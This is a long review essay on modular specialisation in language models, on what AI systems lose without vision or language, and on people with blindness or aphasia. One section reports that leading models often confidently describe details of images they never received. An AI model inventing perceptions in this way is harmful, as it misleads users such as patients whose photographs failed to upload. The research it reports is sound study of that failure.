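In *The LLM Language Network*, published a year earlier, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method from brain scanning. Neuroscientists find a person's language regions by comparing brain activity during sentences with activity during lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi and colleagues showed models 240 sentences and 240 such lists, and picked out the units that responded more strongly to the sentences. When they set the top 1% of these units to zero, the models continued "The quick brown fox" with gibberish, while models that had lost a random 1% still wrote that it jumped over the lazy dog.

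AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for reasoning and social units in the same way, but ablating the reasoning units did specific harm in only three of ten models, and ablating the social units in only four. However, they had chosen units by how strongly the units responded, and a unit can respond strongly to something without affecting the answer. The attribution formula includes the gradient, which is meant to correct for this.

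*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports ablations of English and Chinese neurons in 17 models. Removing the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more than English in every model, but the full double dissociation appeared in only five. Which language seemed separable, and to what degree, depended on whether the researchers ranked neurons by activity or by estimated effect.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) offers another explanation for the gibberish. Some units in language models have values up to twenty times larger than others in the same layer. A search for large differences in activity will tend to select these units, and even rounding their values can severely damage a model's performance. AlKhamissi and colleagues may therefore have disabled units that every task needs, much like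 a super weight, rather than a language network. The units they selected did respond more to language than to equations or computer code, which supports their interpretation but doesn't explain why the models collapsed.

Hanna and colleagues compared "formal" language skills, such as grammar and word meaning, with "functional" ones, such as keeping track of objects or recalling facts. They counted formal reasoning as functional. For each task, they searched for a circuit, a small set of connections between parts of the model that can still do the task when everything outside it receives misleading input. The circuits preserved at least 85% of the model's performance and typically used about 1% to 3% of its connections.

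If grammar had its own region in a model, circuits for different grammatical tasks should overlap much more with each other than with the functional circuits. They overlapped only slightly more, typically 15% between two formal tasks and 11% between a formal and a functional one. Han and colleagues found a much stronger contrast for language, 9.9% against 1.0%, but how modular a model looks depends partly on how many parts the researcher counts. When Han and colleagues used longer lists of neurons, taking the top 5% for each task, overlap across all four domains was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them. That is close to Hanna's result, even though the two teams compared different parts.

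Hanna and colleagues then tested whether a circuit for one task could perform another. A score of 0 matched a model given only misleading input, and a score of 1 matched the intact model. A formal circuit typically scored 0.11 on another formal task but only 0.01 to 0.05 on a task from the other group. When they grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed a separate cluster. This is some evidence for a division, though a score of 0.11 means that the circuits were poor substitutes even within the formal group.

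They also found that every circuit included every MLP in the model, and that most of the connections the circuits shared ran from one MLP to another, through all the layers. An MLP contains thousands of neurons, so different tasks can use the same MLP but different neurons within it. Whether a model looks modular or fully shared may therefore depend on whether researchers remove neurons or whole MLPs.

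### Separate neurons and a shared core

The synergistic core described earlier seems to suggest the opposite of specialised neurons, since it appears to combine information for many kinds of task. But the two lines of research remove different parts, for different reasons:

| | Specialised neurons | Synergistic core |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Neurons in MLPs | Mainly attention heads |
| Reason for choosing a part | It favours the right answer over the answer to an altered question | Its activity and another part's predict later activity only when taken together |
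| Intervention | Giving neurons the activity from the altered question | Removing heads one after another |
| Main result | Large losses in one domain, small ones in others | Larger changes in the output than after random removals |

Both results can be true of the same model. Removing the neurons specialised for one domain would harm mainly that domain, while removing attention heads could harm every domain if those heads deliver information that all the specialised neurons need. Hanna found separate circuits that all run through the same MLPs, which shows that a model can be separated at one scale and shared at another.

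The neurons within a single domain may also depend on each other. Han and colleagues measured whether damage in one domain spreads to the others, so their results provide little evidence about how neurons combine within a domain. Arithmetic could need several groups of neurons at once, so that losing any one group would ruin the calculation without affecting grammar. The clinician who commented on Goertzel and Wigmore's post suspected something similar about working memory in the brain.

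Nobody appears to have tested the two findings together. A direct experiment would remove the synergistic heads from one of Han's six models and measure the loss separately in each of the four domains. If all four domains depend on these heads, performance should fall in all of them. If it fell mostly in formal reasoning, the "core" might be another specialised part. That possibility is hard to rule out from existing experiments because they rely heavily on mathematics problems.

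### Why models might specialise

Biologists have suggested that brains specialise to save energy, since they use less when only a few neurons are active at a time. Han and colleagues point out that this cannot explain specialisation in language models, because their training doesn't penalise active neurons. They propose that specialisation reduces interference. Predicting the end of a detective novel may take logic to narrow down the suspects, social reasoning to find a motive and physical reasoning to follow the path of a bullet. If the same neurons handled all three at once, their signals could get mixed up. Learning could also cause interference, since a change that improves the model's logic could spoil its understanding of motives if both depend on the same neurons.

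This explanation is reasonable, but the study did not test it. One test would be to train some copies of a model on texts that require several kinds of reasoning together, and other copies on texts that keep them apart. If the interference explanation is right, the first group should develop more separate neurons.

Han and colleagues also argue that brains and models arrived at the same solution independently, as bats and birds both evolved wings. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because language models learn from text written by people, who may write differently about motives, sums and falling objects partly because of how their brains divide the work. A model could have picked up the division from that text.

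Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, explain neuron specialisation mainly by the training text. They examined 939,008 neurons in three smaller models and measured how each neuron's activity was divided among English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. About 1% of the neurons had more than 60% of their activity on one type of text. Disabling the 2% of neurons in Mistral-7B whose activity was most concentrated on Chinese ruined the model's predictions of Chinese text but left its predictions of English almost unchanged.

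For school subjects, the same method found no neurons that passed the 60% mark. This held for mathematics and physics, biology and medicine, the humanities, and elementary science, even though a simple classifier could identify a question's subject from the model's activity. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that separate neurons form only where the training text falls into separate vocabularies. Chinese and English share few words, whereas biology and physics questions are both written in academic English.

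"Only" is probably too strong. Han and colleagues found separation among kinds of reasoning that were all tested mainly in English, though they used much larger models and measured effect instead of activity. Even in Armstrong's own experiments, disabling the neurons most selective for a subject lowered scores on that subject by 12 to 18 percentage points and on others by only 3 to 8. This shows some specialisation by subject, though much less sharp than by language.

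One of their results shows that the label on a group of neurons can be misleading about what disabling them will affect. In all three models, disabling the code neurons lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 16 to 24 percentage points more than disabling random neurons did. Llama-3.2-3B got 5% of the problems right with its code neurons disabled, compared with 29% with random neurons disabled. The problems were in English, but disabling the English neurons had a smaller effect in every model and almost none in two of them. The large effect of the code neurons fits Han's finding that mathematics and code share many neurons. The exact figures are uncertain, because one model's score rose by 5 points when random neurons were disabled, which should not have helped it.

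Developers can also build specialised modules into a model. The Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners, by AlKhamissi and colleagues, splits a model's layers into four expert modules, inspired by the brain's networks for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. According to Han and colleagues, this design preserved reasoning performance and made the model easier to interpret and steer. This result shows that a model can work well with such modules, but not that it needs them.

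### Removing a subject on purpose

Some developers want to remove part of a model, for example so that it is good at biology in general but has no useful knowledge of biological weapons. Armstrong's results suggest that removing such knowledge after training will be difficult, because a subject has few neurons of its own.

One solution is to decide during training where the knowledge will go. Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2024, called gradient routing. It lets training text about a chosen subject change only a reserved set of connections, which developers can delete later. In one experiment, they trained a small model on children's stories and routed the stories about forests to reserved neurons. Deleting those neurons made the model much worse at predicting forest stories. It also made the model somewhat worse at predicting other stories, so the separation was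 incomplete even though the model had been trained for it. The method therefore ends with a little further training to repair that damage.

The other solution is to keep the subject out of the training data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtering out texts related to biological threats and training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The missing knowledge was also hard to add later, even with up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats.

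These models are more like a person who never had a particular sense than one who lost it. They could still use information about biological threats when the prompt included it, so they lacked the facts but not the ability to reason about them. Their general ability survived without this one body of facts, but a sense or a language is a much larger thing to lose because a system learns so much through it.

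## Taking vision or language away from an AI system

How much a model learns through vision depends on how its developers joined vision to language. The usual method is to take a finished language model and attach an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes one such model, Qwen 2.5 VL. Its encoder processes the picture in small patches, a connecting network converts the results into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them together with the question. The developers first trained the encoder to match pictures with captions, then trained all three parts together on questions about pictures.

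The other method is to train one model on text and pictures from the start. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this without a separate encoder. They cut each picture into squares of 32 by 32 pixels, and a single layer turned each square into something the model could process like a word.

Parts trained separately may work together less well. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) compares a pretrained image encoder with one trained jointly with the rest of the model. The two did equally well when the language model also started from scratch. When the language model had already been trained on a trillion tokens of text, the pretrained encoder did worse, mostly on charts, text in images and questions about visual detail. The proposed explanation is that a new encoder can adapt to the language model from its first training step,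 while the language model has to reshape a pretrained encoder's features.

### What removing vision means

The simplest way to take vision away is to withhold the picture, which works on both kinds of model and is like blindfolding a person. If the model has an attached encoder, a researcher can also disconnect it, but this has much the same effect because training on pictures has already changed the remaining language model. To study a model that never had vision, the researcher has to use the language model from before the encoder was attached.

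A model trained on images and text from the start has no earlier text-only version. Deleting the layer that takes in pixels stops the model from processing new images, but what it learned from earlier ones remains in connections it also uses for text. To find out what vision contributed, a researcher has to train a second model without images, or identify what the first model learned from images and ablate it.

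### An early test with GPT-4

*Analyzing the Roles of Language and Vision in Learning from Limited Data* (Chen, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) was an early direct attempt to measure what language and vision each contribute. The task was to sort 2,500 photographs into 86 everyday categories, such as crab, necklace and guinea pig. GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, received the photographs, while GPT-4 received only the tags that people had attached to them on Flickr, a photo-sharing site. Chen and colleagues deleted each photograph's category name from its tags and gave GPT-4 three labelled examples from each category.

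They also wanted to remove prior knowledge and reasoning, but nobody can cleanly remove either one from a language model. They limited GPT-4's use of its knowledge by replacing the category names with invented words. To limit reasoning, they replaced GPT-4 with a simple classifier that worked on numerical summaries of the tags.

| Version | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, no examples | Photographs | 90.1% |
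| GPT-4 with examples | Tags | 69.8% |
| GPT-4 without examples | Tags | 43.1% |
| GPT-4 with examples and invented category names | Tags | 37.0% |
| Simple classifier with examples | Tags | 45.0% |
| Pretrained image classifier with examples | Photographs | 45.6% |
| Untrained image classifier with examples | Photographs | 0.8% |

The full version without vision kept a little over three quarters of GPT-4V's score. But this comparison favours GPT-4, which had 258 labelled examples. GPT-4V had none because the software limited how many images fitted in one prompt. When neither had examples, GPT-4 scored 43.1% and GPT-4V scored 90.1%, so the version without vision kept less than half.

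GPT-4 could not see the photographs in this experiment, but it had tags written by people who had seen them. The tags on one picture of a guinea pig included "rodent", "pocket pet" and "cavy", another name for the animal.

The three losses within the text version look like those of a synergistic architecture. Removing examples, knowledge or reasoning lowered the score by 27, 33 and 25 points respectively. These losses add up to 85 points, more than the whole version's score of 70, so the components must have depended on each other. It is less clear what the components were, because invented category names leave GPT-4's knowledge intact and only make it harder to use, and replacing GPT-4 with a simple classifier removes much more than reasoning.

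The 45.6% for vision without language is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI had not released GPT-4V's image encoder and Chen and colleagues instead used a much smaller network with much less training, as they acknowledge. Nobody appears to have repeated the whole experiment on later models, but several teams have since tested parts of it with better controls.

### Visual tests without the pictures

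In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Google's Gemini on six widely used visual benchmarks with the pictures removed. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with pictures.

This is weaker evidence of robustness than it sounds, because no system can see a fracture in an X-ray it never received. If a model answers correctly without the picture, either the question did not need it or the model guessed correctly. On MMMU-Pro, a set of 1,730 academic questions with four options each, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with pictures and 47.9% without, so it kept 63% of its score. Guessing alone would give 25%. If we count only the points above that, GPT-5.1 kept 22.9 of 51.0, or 45%.

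*MMGist* (2026) names two further causes. The wording of a question or its options can give away the answer, and some questions ask for facts the model already knows. Five models averaged 66.7% without pictures on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams. According to *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), the same problem led Goyal and colleagues to rebalance a question set in 2017.

Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on the public questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays, and then tested it on questions it had not seen. It outscored every leading model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in the questions, which would not help a doctor with a new patient.

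Other benchmarks depend more on their pictures. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tests 28 models on 1,116 science questions, and *KMMMU* (2026) contains questions in Korean from many academic subjects. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) contains 522 tasks about what a picture or video shows, such as whether a musician could reach the conductor without standing up.

| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Share kept |
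|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% |
| *Science Edge Evaluation*, mean of 28 models | 35.5% | 21.0% | 59% |
| *KMMMU*, Gemini 3 Flash | 45.2% | 20.4% | 45% |
| *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 6.6% | 12% |

GPT-6 Astra is the most capable of the models named here, but it kept the smallest share of its performance without images. Many of the few questions it still answered correctly had only two possible answers, and on those it did about as well as random guessing. The share a model keeps therefore depends heavily on the questions and is a poor measure of how well its general intelligence would survive losing vision.

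Filtering out the flawed questions can distort the result in the other direction. Asadi and colleagues took three benchmarks and deleted every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the picture, which removed about three quarters of them. On the remaining questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy with pictures fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, less than the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The filter itself explains at least part of this drop, because if pictures made no difference to a model's answers, the filter would remove every question the model gets right and leave only those it gets wrong.

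Blindfolded people know that they cannot see, but the models in these tests often answered as if they could. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, only 9.2% of the answers given without images mentioned that an image was missing. Asadi and colleagues found that leading models confidently described details of nonexistent pictures more than 60% of the time. If a patient's photograph fails to upload, a model may therefore diagnose skin cancer from a picture it never received. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the picture was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested, so even the score without pictures depends on the wording of the prompt.

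### What pictures add to reasoning about text

To measure what a model has learned from pictures, researchers need models that differ only in their training. Wu and colleagues trained models of six sizes on 250 billion tokens of text plus 0 to 75 billion tokens of picture material. Average scores on 16 text benchmarks were about the same with and without the pictures. However, the researchers estimated that a model trained with the largest share of pictures needed about 17% more total computing to predict text as well as one trained on text alone.

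The models trained with pictures did better on mazes and maps described in words. But the picture material also contained captions, so the extra text could have helped. A follow-up, *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), removed this difference by training pairs of models on the same text in the same order, captions included. One model in each pair received the pictures, and the other received blank padding of the same length.

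The padding barely affected how well the models predicted ordinary text, with the error differing by at most 0.13%. Average scores on 15 general language benchmarks, including mathematics, logic and programming, were also similar. On text-only tests of spatial reasoning, the largest model scored 44.3% when trained with pictures and 39.9% when trained without them. The clearest gains were in locating objects, following routes and planning. For example, the model trained with pictures solved 27.6% of problems about stacking blocks in a given order, while the one trained without them solved 21.0%.

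Most of the spatial ability came from text, though. Among the models that never received a picture, the score rose from 15.1% at the smallest size to 39.9% at the largest, where pictures added only 4.4 points. Even this advantage is uncertain, because it was about 1.2 points at the two next largest sizes and a second training run might give a different figure.

Language seems to help vision more than vision helps language. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) reports this asymmetry, and *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes an experiment that kept visual training fixed at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text. Visual understanding improved with every addition. Some improvement is expected, because a model trained on little text will struggle with any written question about a picture. But the models also got better at generating pictures without any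 text prompt, which is harder to explain by a better grasp of written questions.

All of these models learned from text and pictures together. Later training on text alone can have mixed effects. *Magistral* (2025) reports that such training did not harm the visual scores of models that could already process images, and raised one model's score on MMMU, a benchmark of academic questions with pictures, by 5 points to 70%. However, the five models in *MMGist* averaged 51.2% on MMMU without seeing any pictures, so a higher score may reflect better reasoning rather than better perception. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) measured reasoning and perception separately in models that process text, images and sound. Text-only training improved their reasoning about pictures and sound but worsened their perception.

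### Ablating traces of vision

If a model has learned from pictures, its reasoning about text may come to rely on what it learned. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, tested this by ablation. They averaged a model's internal representations of words, did the same for pieces of pictures, and took the direction v that leads from one average to the other. While the model worked on text, they removed from its running total h whatever lay along that direction:

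new h = h − (h · v) v

If h were (3, 4) and v pointed along the first coordinate, the ablation would change h to (0, 4). It leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged.

In Chameleon-7B, a model that learned text and pictures together, removing this direction at one layer lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on text problems about following navigation instructions and raised it by 5.6 points on logical expressions. In a similar test on a block of layers, none of 101 random directions had as strong an effect. Zhang and colleagues call the result a double dissociation, but that would also require showing that removing something else damages logic and spares navigation.

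They also argue that training with pictures created this dependence, because removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model, lowered its score on the navigation task by only 2.0 points. This is weak evidence, because separately trained models can represent the same thing along different directions, and LLaMA might have its own spatial direction that the test missed. The comparison is better for the Qwen family, where the visual model was built from the language model. Removing a direction taken from Qwen2.5-VL also selectively damaged the text-only Qwen2.5-7B, so at least part of the structure existed before the training with pictures.

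The result varied among the ten models tested. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the ablation barely affected navigation but impaired other tasks. In BAGEL, a model that interprets and generates images, it lowered the school mathematics score by 53.6 points, so the damage extended far beyond spatial problems.

Chameleon lost 27.6 points, much more than the 4.4 points that separated the largest models in *More Than Seeing*. The models and tests are too different for a precise comparison, but a gap in this direction makes sense because a model trained without images can learn to solve spatial problems from text, while an ablated model cannot relearn.

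Some of the components a model needs for using pictures are easier to separate from those it needs for recalling facts. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies cases where a picture contradicts what a model has learned, such as a photograph of a blue strawberry. Ablating the attention heads that promote the remembered answer changed 68% to 96% of the answers that had followed memory, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of those that had followed the picture. The separation was sometimes less clean in a second version of the test, where ablation changed up to 40.6% of the picture-based answers.

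### Seeing without language

The opposite experiment is to train a visual system without words. Many image encoders learn from captions, and researchers had long found them better for answering questions about pictures than encoders that learn from images alone. But the two kinds had usually learned from different images. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, trained both on the same 2 billion images, with captions for only one kind.

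They tested encoders with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 16 sets of questions about pictures. The encoders trained with captions stopped improving at about 3 billion parameters, but those trained without captions kept improving and had the higher average score from 5 billion upwards. Even on questions about charts and text in pictures, the encoders trained without captions nearly matched the others. This is a much fairer test of vision without language than the 2024 experiment, which used a small image classifier.

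An image encoder cannot understand a question or give an answer, though. Fan and colleagues connected each encoder to a language model, Llama-3 8B, which they trained to use the encoder's output. The encoder itself stayed fixed, so its visual features came from images alone, but the complete system depended on language. Some language also entered through the images. Training on a larger share of images that contained writing improved performance on charts and text, even though the encoder was given no explanation of what the writing meant.

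Without a language model, such an encoder can still support tasks such as classifying images, outlining objects and estimating depth, once researchers have trained a small add-on for each. These abilities are useful, but they fall well short of general intelligence.

Video models come closer because they can attempt a new task without extra training. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's video generator Veo 3 a starting image and a written instruction, then checked whether the eight-second video it produced contained a solution. For a maze, they asked for a red circle to slide along the path to a green one without crossing a wall.

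Veo 3 could outline objects, edit images and continue simple visual patterns, and some of its videos showed floating objects and reflections behaving correctly. It solved 78% of mazes on a 5-by-5 grid when it had ten attempts at each, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. A person or program still has to identify the correct attempt. Veo 3 scored 0.77 on edge detection, also with ten attempts, while a specialised program scored 0.90. Veo 3 often kept animating a scene after completing the task, which could spoil a correct result.

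Veo was not working without language either, because it received every task in words. On a test of completing symmetrical patterns, changing the wording changed its success rate by as much as 64 percentage points. Google's software also used a language model to rewrite the instructions before Veo received them. Wiedemer and colleagues think that this language model, not Veo, probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not reliably solve the mazes, symmetry puzzles or a robot navigation task from the image alone, so Veo's video generation probably contributed to solving those.

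Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Veo 3 on small mazes drawn with text characters but worse on 9-by-9 mazes. Working through a problem in pictures may therefore have its own advantages. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) also describes models that reason in images or internal numbers instead of words and outperform step-by-step verbal reasoning on several tasks.

These systems don't settle whether broad general intelligence is possible in an AI without language. Researchers usually set tasks in words, so a system without language might fail only because it can't interpret the instructions. Visual examples could replace some instructions, but it is hard to imagine how images alone could convey a request for a legal opinion.

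### Second-hand knowledge of the visible world

Removing pictures from a model's training is much easier than removing what people have learned by looking. A language model learns to predict the next word, which often depends on how something looks. To continue "The lemon ripened from green to", a model needs to have learned the colour of lemons. Directions past the church and over the bridge contain information about a town's layout. The people who wrote these texts could see, so a model can learn from what they saw, much as people blind from birth learn about colours from conversation.

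Chen and colleagues cite work in which text-only models' representations of colours, tastes and the sounds of instruments corresponded well with human judgements. The block-stacking results in *More Than Seeing* are consistent with this, since a model that had never received a picture still solved about a fifth of the problems.

Text is an incomplete source of visual knowledge because writers rarely mention what readers can see for themselves, and no amount of reading reveals what is in a photograph taken this morning. This helps explain how a model without access to images can know a great deal about guinea pigs but still need someone's tags to tell that a photograph contains one.

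The success of text-only models therefore doesn't show that they could have developed if nobody had ever seen anything. A stricter experiment would remove descriptions of the visible world from the training text, as O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about biological threats. That would be much harder, because almost every story, recipe and set of directions describes something its writer saw.

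## People who lose, or never have, sight or language

People blind from birth also learn about the visible world from people who can see it, but unlike a text-only model they can touch a lemon, hear a dog and climb a staircase. If human reasoning could not work without sight, they would have trouble with far more than seeing. Language is a harder case, because people use it to learn almost everything else. The effects of losing it depend heavily on whether the loss comes in adulthood or in early childhood.

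### Growing up blind

*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* cites evidence that people blind from birth acquire much the same knowledge of objects and events as sighted people, including things that sighted people usually learn by looking. It contrasts this evidence with Aristotle's view that nobody can think without mental images, an intuition many sighted people share. Some evidence suggests that people blind from birth understand complicated sentences better than sighted people do.

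*Spatial Language Processing in the Blind* reviews research in which blind people also did nearly as well as sighted people on several spatial tasks, though not always by the same method. When asked to imagine a pattern in a grid, sighted participants pictured it, while blind participants kept track of coordinates. The two methods are degenerate in the biological sense, meaning that they do the same job in different ways.

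Blind people's knowledge of colour and appearance has gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) describes an experiment by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants accurately named the colours of fruit and vegetables, but a few did not. The blind participants did not use colour when sorting the same items into groups. In another experiment, by Kim and colleagues, blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows.

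The gaps seem to depend on what people talk about. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* (2026) notes that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of natural things (such as bananas) and objects whose colour has a purpose (such as stop signs) than about the colours of other manufactured objects. A parent may well explain that stop signs are red so that drivers notice them, but has little reason to mention the colour of a mug.

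Blind and sighted people differ most clearly in their concepts of animals, perhaps because few people get to handle animals such as crows. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025), blind participants listed fewer perceptual features of animals than sighted participants did. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind and sighted people also judged the similarity of birds differently, yet the brains of the blind participants still had regions specialised for living things. The blind participants' judgements need not be worse, since sighted people in industrialised societies tend to compare animals by their looks, whereas experts rely more on behaviour and habitat.

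### New work for the visual cortex

In 2011 Marina Bedny and colleagues reported that in people born blind, part of the visual cortex responds to sentences much as the brain's usual language regions do. The response grows as the language becomes more complex, according to studies cited in *Neural representation of nouns and verbs in congenitally blind and sighted individuals* (2025).

Damage to a brain region can prove that the region contributes to a task, which a response in a scanner cannot do. *Resting state functional connectivity in early blind humans* describes people blind from an early age who lost the ability to read Braille after a stroke in the visual cortex, although they could still feel things and understand speech. Magnetic pulses applied to the visual cortex similarly left people unable to identify Braille letters that they could still feel. The visual cortex therefore contributes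 to reading Braille but is not needed to understand speech.

Researchers disagree about how this happens. One theory, which *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (2026) reviews, holds that each region has a job that does not depend on a particular sense. An area that responds to visual motion in sighted people responds to moving sounds and touches in blind people, as the theory predicts. Responses to language are harder to explain this way. *Spoken language processing activates the primary visual cortex* (2023) reports that the primary visual cortex responds to speech in sighted people too, so blindness may strengthen a connection that everyone has.

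Blindness from birth thus removes a source of information but leaves a large area of cortex free for other uses. This extra cortex might explain why people born blind understand complicated sentences better than sighted people, although they may simply have more practice relying on words alone.

### Calculating without grammar

Global aphasia is a severe loss of the ability to produce and understand language, usually after a large stroke in the left hemisphere. In *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), Varley, Klessinger and colleagues studied three men in their fifties who were close to this condition. They still understood many single words, but none could build a sentence, and between them they correctly named one of 60 pictures aloud.

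The researchers wanted to know whether the men could still use structure in mathematics. "The man killed the lion" and "The lion killed the man" contain the same words, so a reader needs grammar to tell who died. Similarly, 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 contain the same numbers but have different answers because the order is different.

| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentences about who did what (of 100; guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
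| Written sentences about who did what (of 100; guessing gives 50) | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Subtractions in both orders (of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Divisions in both orders (of 40) | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Problems with brackets (of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

The bracket problems included 36 ÷ (3 × 2). The answer is 6, but someone who ignores the brackets and works from left to right gets 24. The three men made that kind of mistake only four times, once and twice respectively, so most of their wrong answers had some other cause. They could also produce new structures. When asked for increasingly large numbers that stayed below 3, S.O. wrote 2.9, 2.99, 2.995 and so on.

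They were probably not reciting the sums silently in words. S.O. chose the right written number word for only 14% of the quantities he saw, but wrote the right digits for all of them. He and S.A. had trouble with number words in general but still calculated with two- and three-digit numbers.

The phrase "without grammar" may be too strong for S.O., a former university professor with advanced mathematical training, who could still tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 35 of 40 cases. The other two men in the study were near chance. Nobody had tested the men before their illnesses, so we do not know how much mathematical ability they lost. They had also had at least three years to recover, and a test in the first week might have found a larger loss.

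Varley and colleagues leave open why the damage impaired the men's language but spared their mathematics. The two abilities might each have their own mechanism for handling structure, or they might share one that the damage cut off from language. Either way, the men did not need to turn a calculation into a sentence to solve it.

Varley and Michael Siegal had earlier found that another patient without grammar could pass a false-belief test. The patient saw that a familiar container held something unexpected, and understood that someone who had not looked inside would expect the usual contents. Children usually start to pass such tests at about four.

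### Is language a tool for thinking?

In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) use cases like these to argue that thought doesn't require language. People with severe aphasia have planned, solved logical and causal problems, found their way around and worked out what others believed. If any of these kinds of thinking required words or grammar, the patients should have failed at it.

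Brain scans of healthy people support the same conclusion. The language network, a set of connected areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds to word meanings and sentence structure in speech, writing and sign language. It does not respond to arithmetic or wordless puzzles, which activate the multiple-demand network. Thinking about other people's minds activates a third network. Fedorenko and colleagues add that good language does not guarantee good reasoning, and they call the whole pattern a double dissociation.

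They also point to features that make languages efficient for passing on information, such as the fact that common words tend to be short. This part of the case is weaker, because a language that suits conversation may still be useful for thinking.

They also describe the language network as a redundant architecture. Small injuries within the network do not cause severe or lasting loss of language, apparently because its areas do similar work. Damage to the small areas that plan speech movements or recognise speech sounds is more likely to cause a deficit, because no other area does the same job. A stroke therefore has to destroy much of the language network before researchers can use it to test whether thought survives without that network.

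Other research on aphasia, however, has linked language impairment to poorer reasoning. For *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment*, Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) gave stroke patients two reasoning tests that require no speech. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and has to discover which rule applies. In Raven's matrices, the person chooses the piece that completes a visual pattern. The patients with the worst language also tended to do worst on these tests.

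*Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language* describes a further study in which the matrix problems were divided into two groups. Some could be solved by matching a visual pattern, while others required working out relations among several shapes. Patients with aphasia had disproportionate trouble with the relational problems. This makes poor eyesight or general slowness a less likely explanation and suggests that people may use silent speech to keep track of complicated relations.

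The correlation has other possible causes, though. A large stroke can damage language areas and nearby regions that support reasoning, so both abilities would suffer even if neither needed the other. Patients may also misunderstand the task. *Under pressure*, a study of people with aphasia after a stroke, points out that examiners normally explain even a picture-based reasoning test aloud.

A patient who reasons well with almost no language is better evidence on whether language is necessary, because the size of the stroke cannot explain the patient's success. But such a patient may have compensated, for example by learning to draw problems that other people talk themselves through. Baldo's results could then show what usually happens after aphasia, and Varley's could show what is possible, which would mean that language helps with some reasoning but is not essential to it.

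Many defenders of language as an aid to thought hold a similar position. Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence*, argue that people and machines exposed to language acquire a compressed model of the world, including many of the concepts and causal relations that human thought depends on. For instance, calling nine scattered objects "nine" replaces a complicated sight with one symbol. Fedorenko and colleagues accept the example but reply that the symbol need not belong to language. The digit 9 serves the same purpose, and arithmetic with digits does not activate the language network.

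The reply works well for an adult who already knows what 9 means. It applies less to how people learn that meaning, which is where Lupyan's argument is strongest. An adult who loses language after decades of conversation and reading may keep most of what they learned through it.

The philosopher Guy Dove told The New York Times (2024) that Fedorenko and her colleagues were going too far. Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, argues that language is no more "for" something than art is, and that it creates thoughts instead of merely expressing them. If language created all thoughts, people with severe aphasia should be unable to form new ones, which is hard to reconcile with S.O.'s lists of numbers.

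The newspaper also quoted the linguist Kyle Mahowald, who suspected that AI systems trained on text were starting to imitate the brain's language network but falling short on reasoning. A year later, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics. This fits the idea that a learner can pick up a great deal of reasoning from text, although newer models are also trained by solving problems.

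### Growing up without a language

Most deaf children have hearing parents who do not know a sign language, so they may have little access to any language for years unless someone teaches them one early. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) reviews studies in which such children learned to pass false-belief tests later than usual, as their delayed language developed. Their vocabulary and their understanding of sentences such as "She thinks that the box is empty" both predicted their success. The tests used minimal language, so the children's difficulty was probably with reasoning about beliefs.

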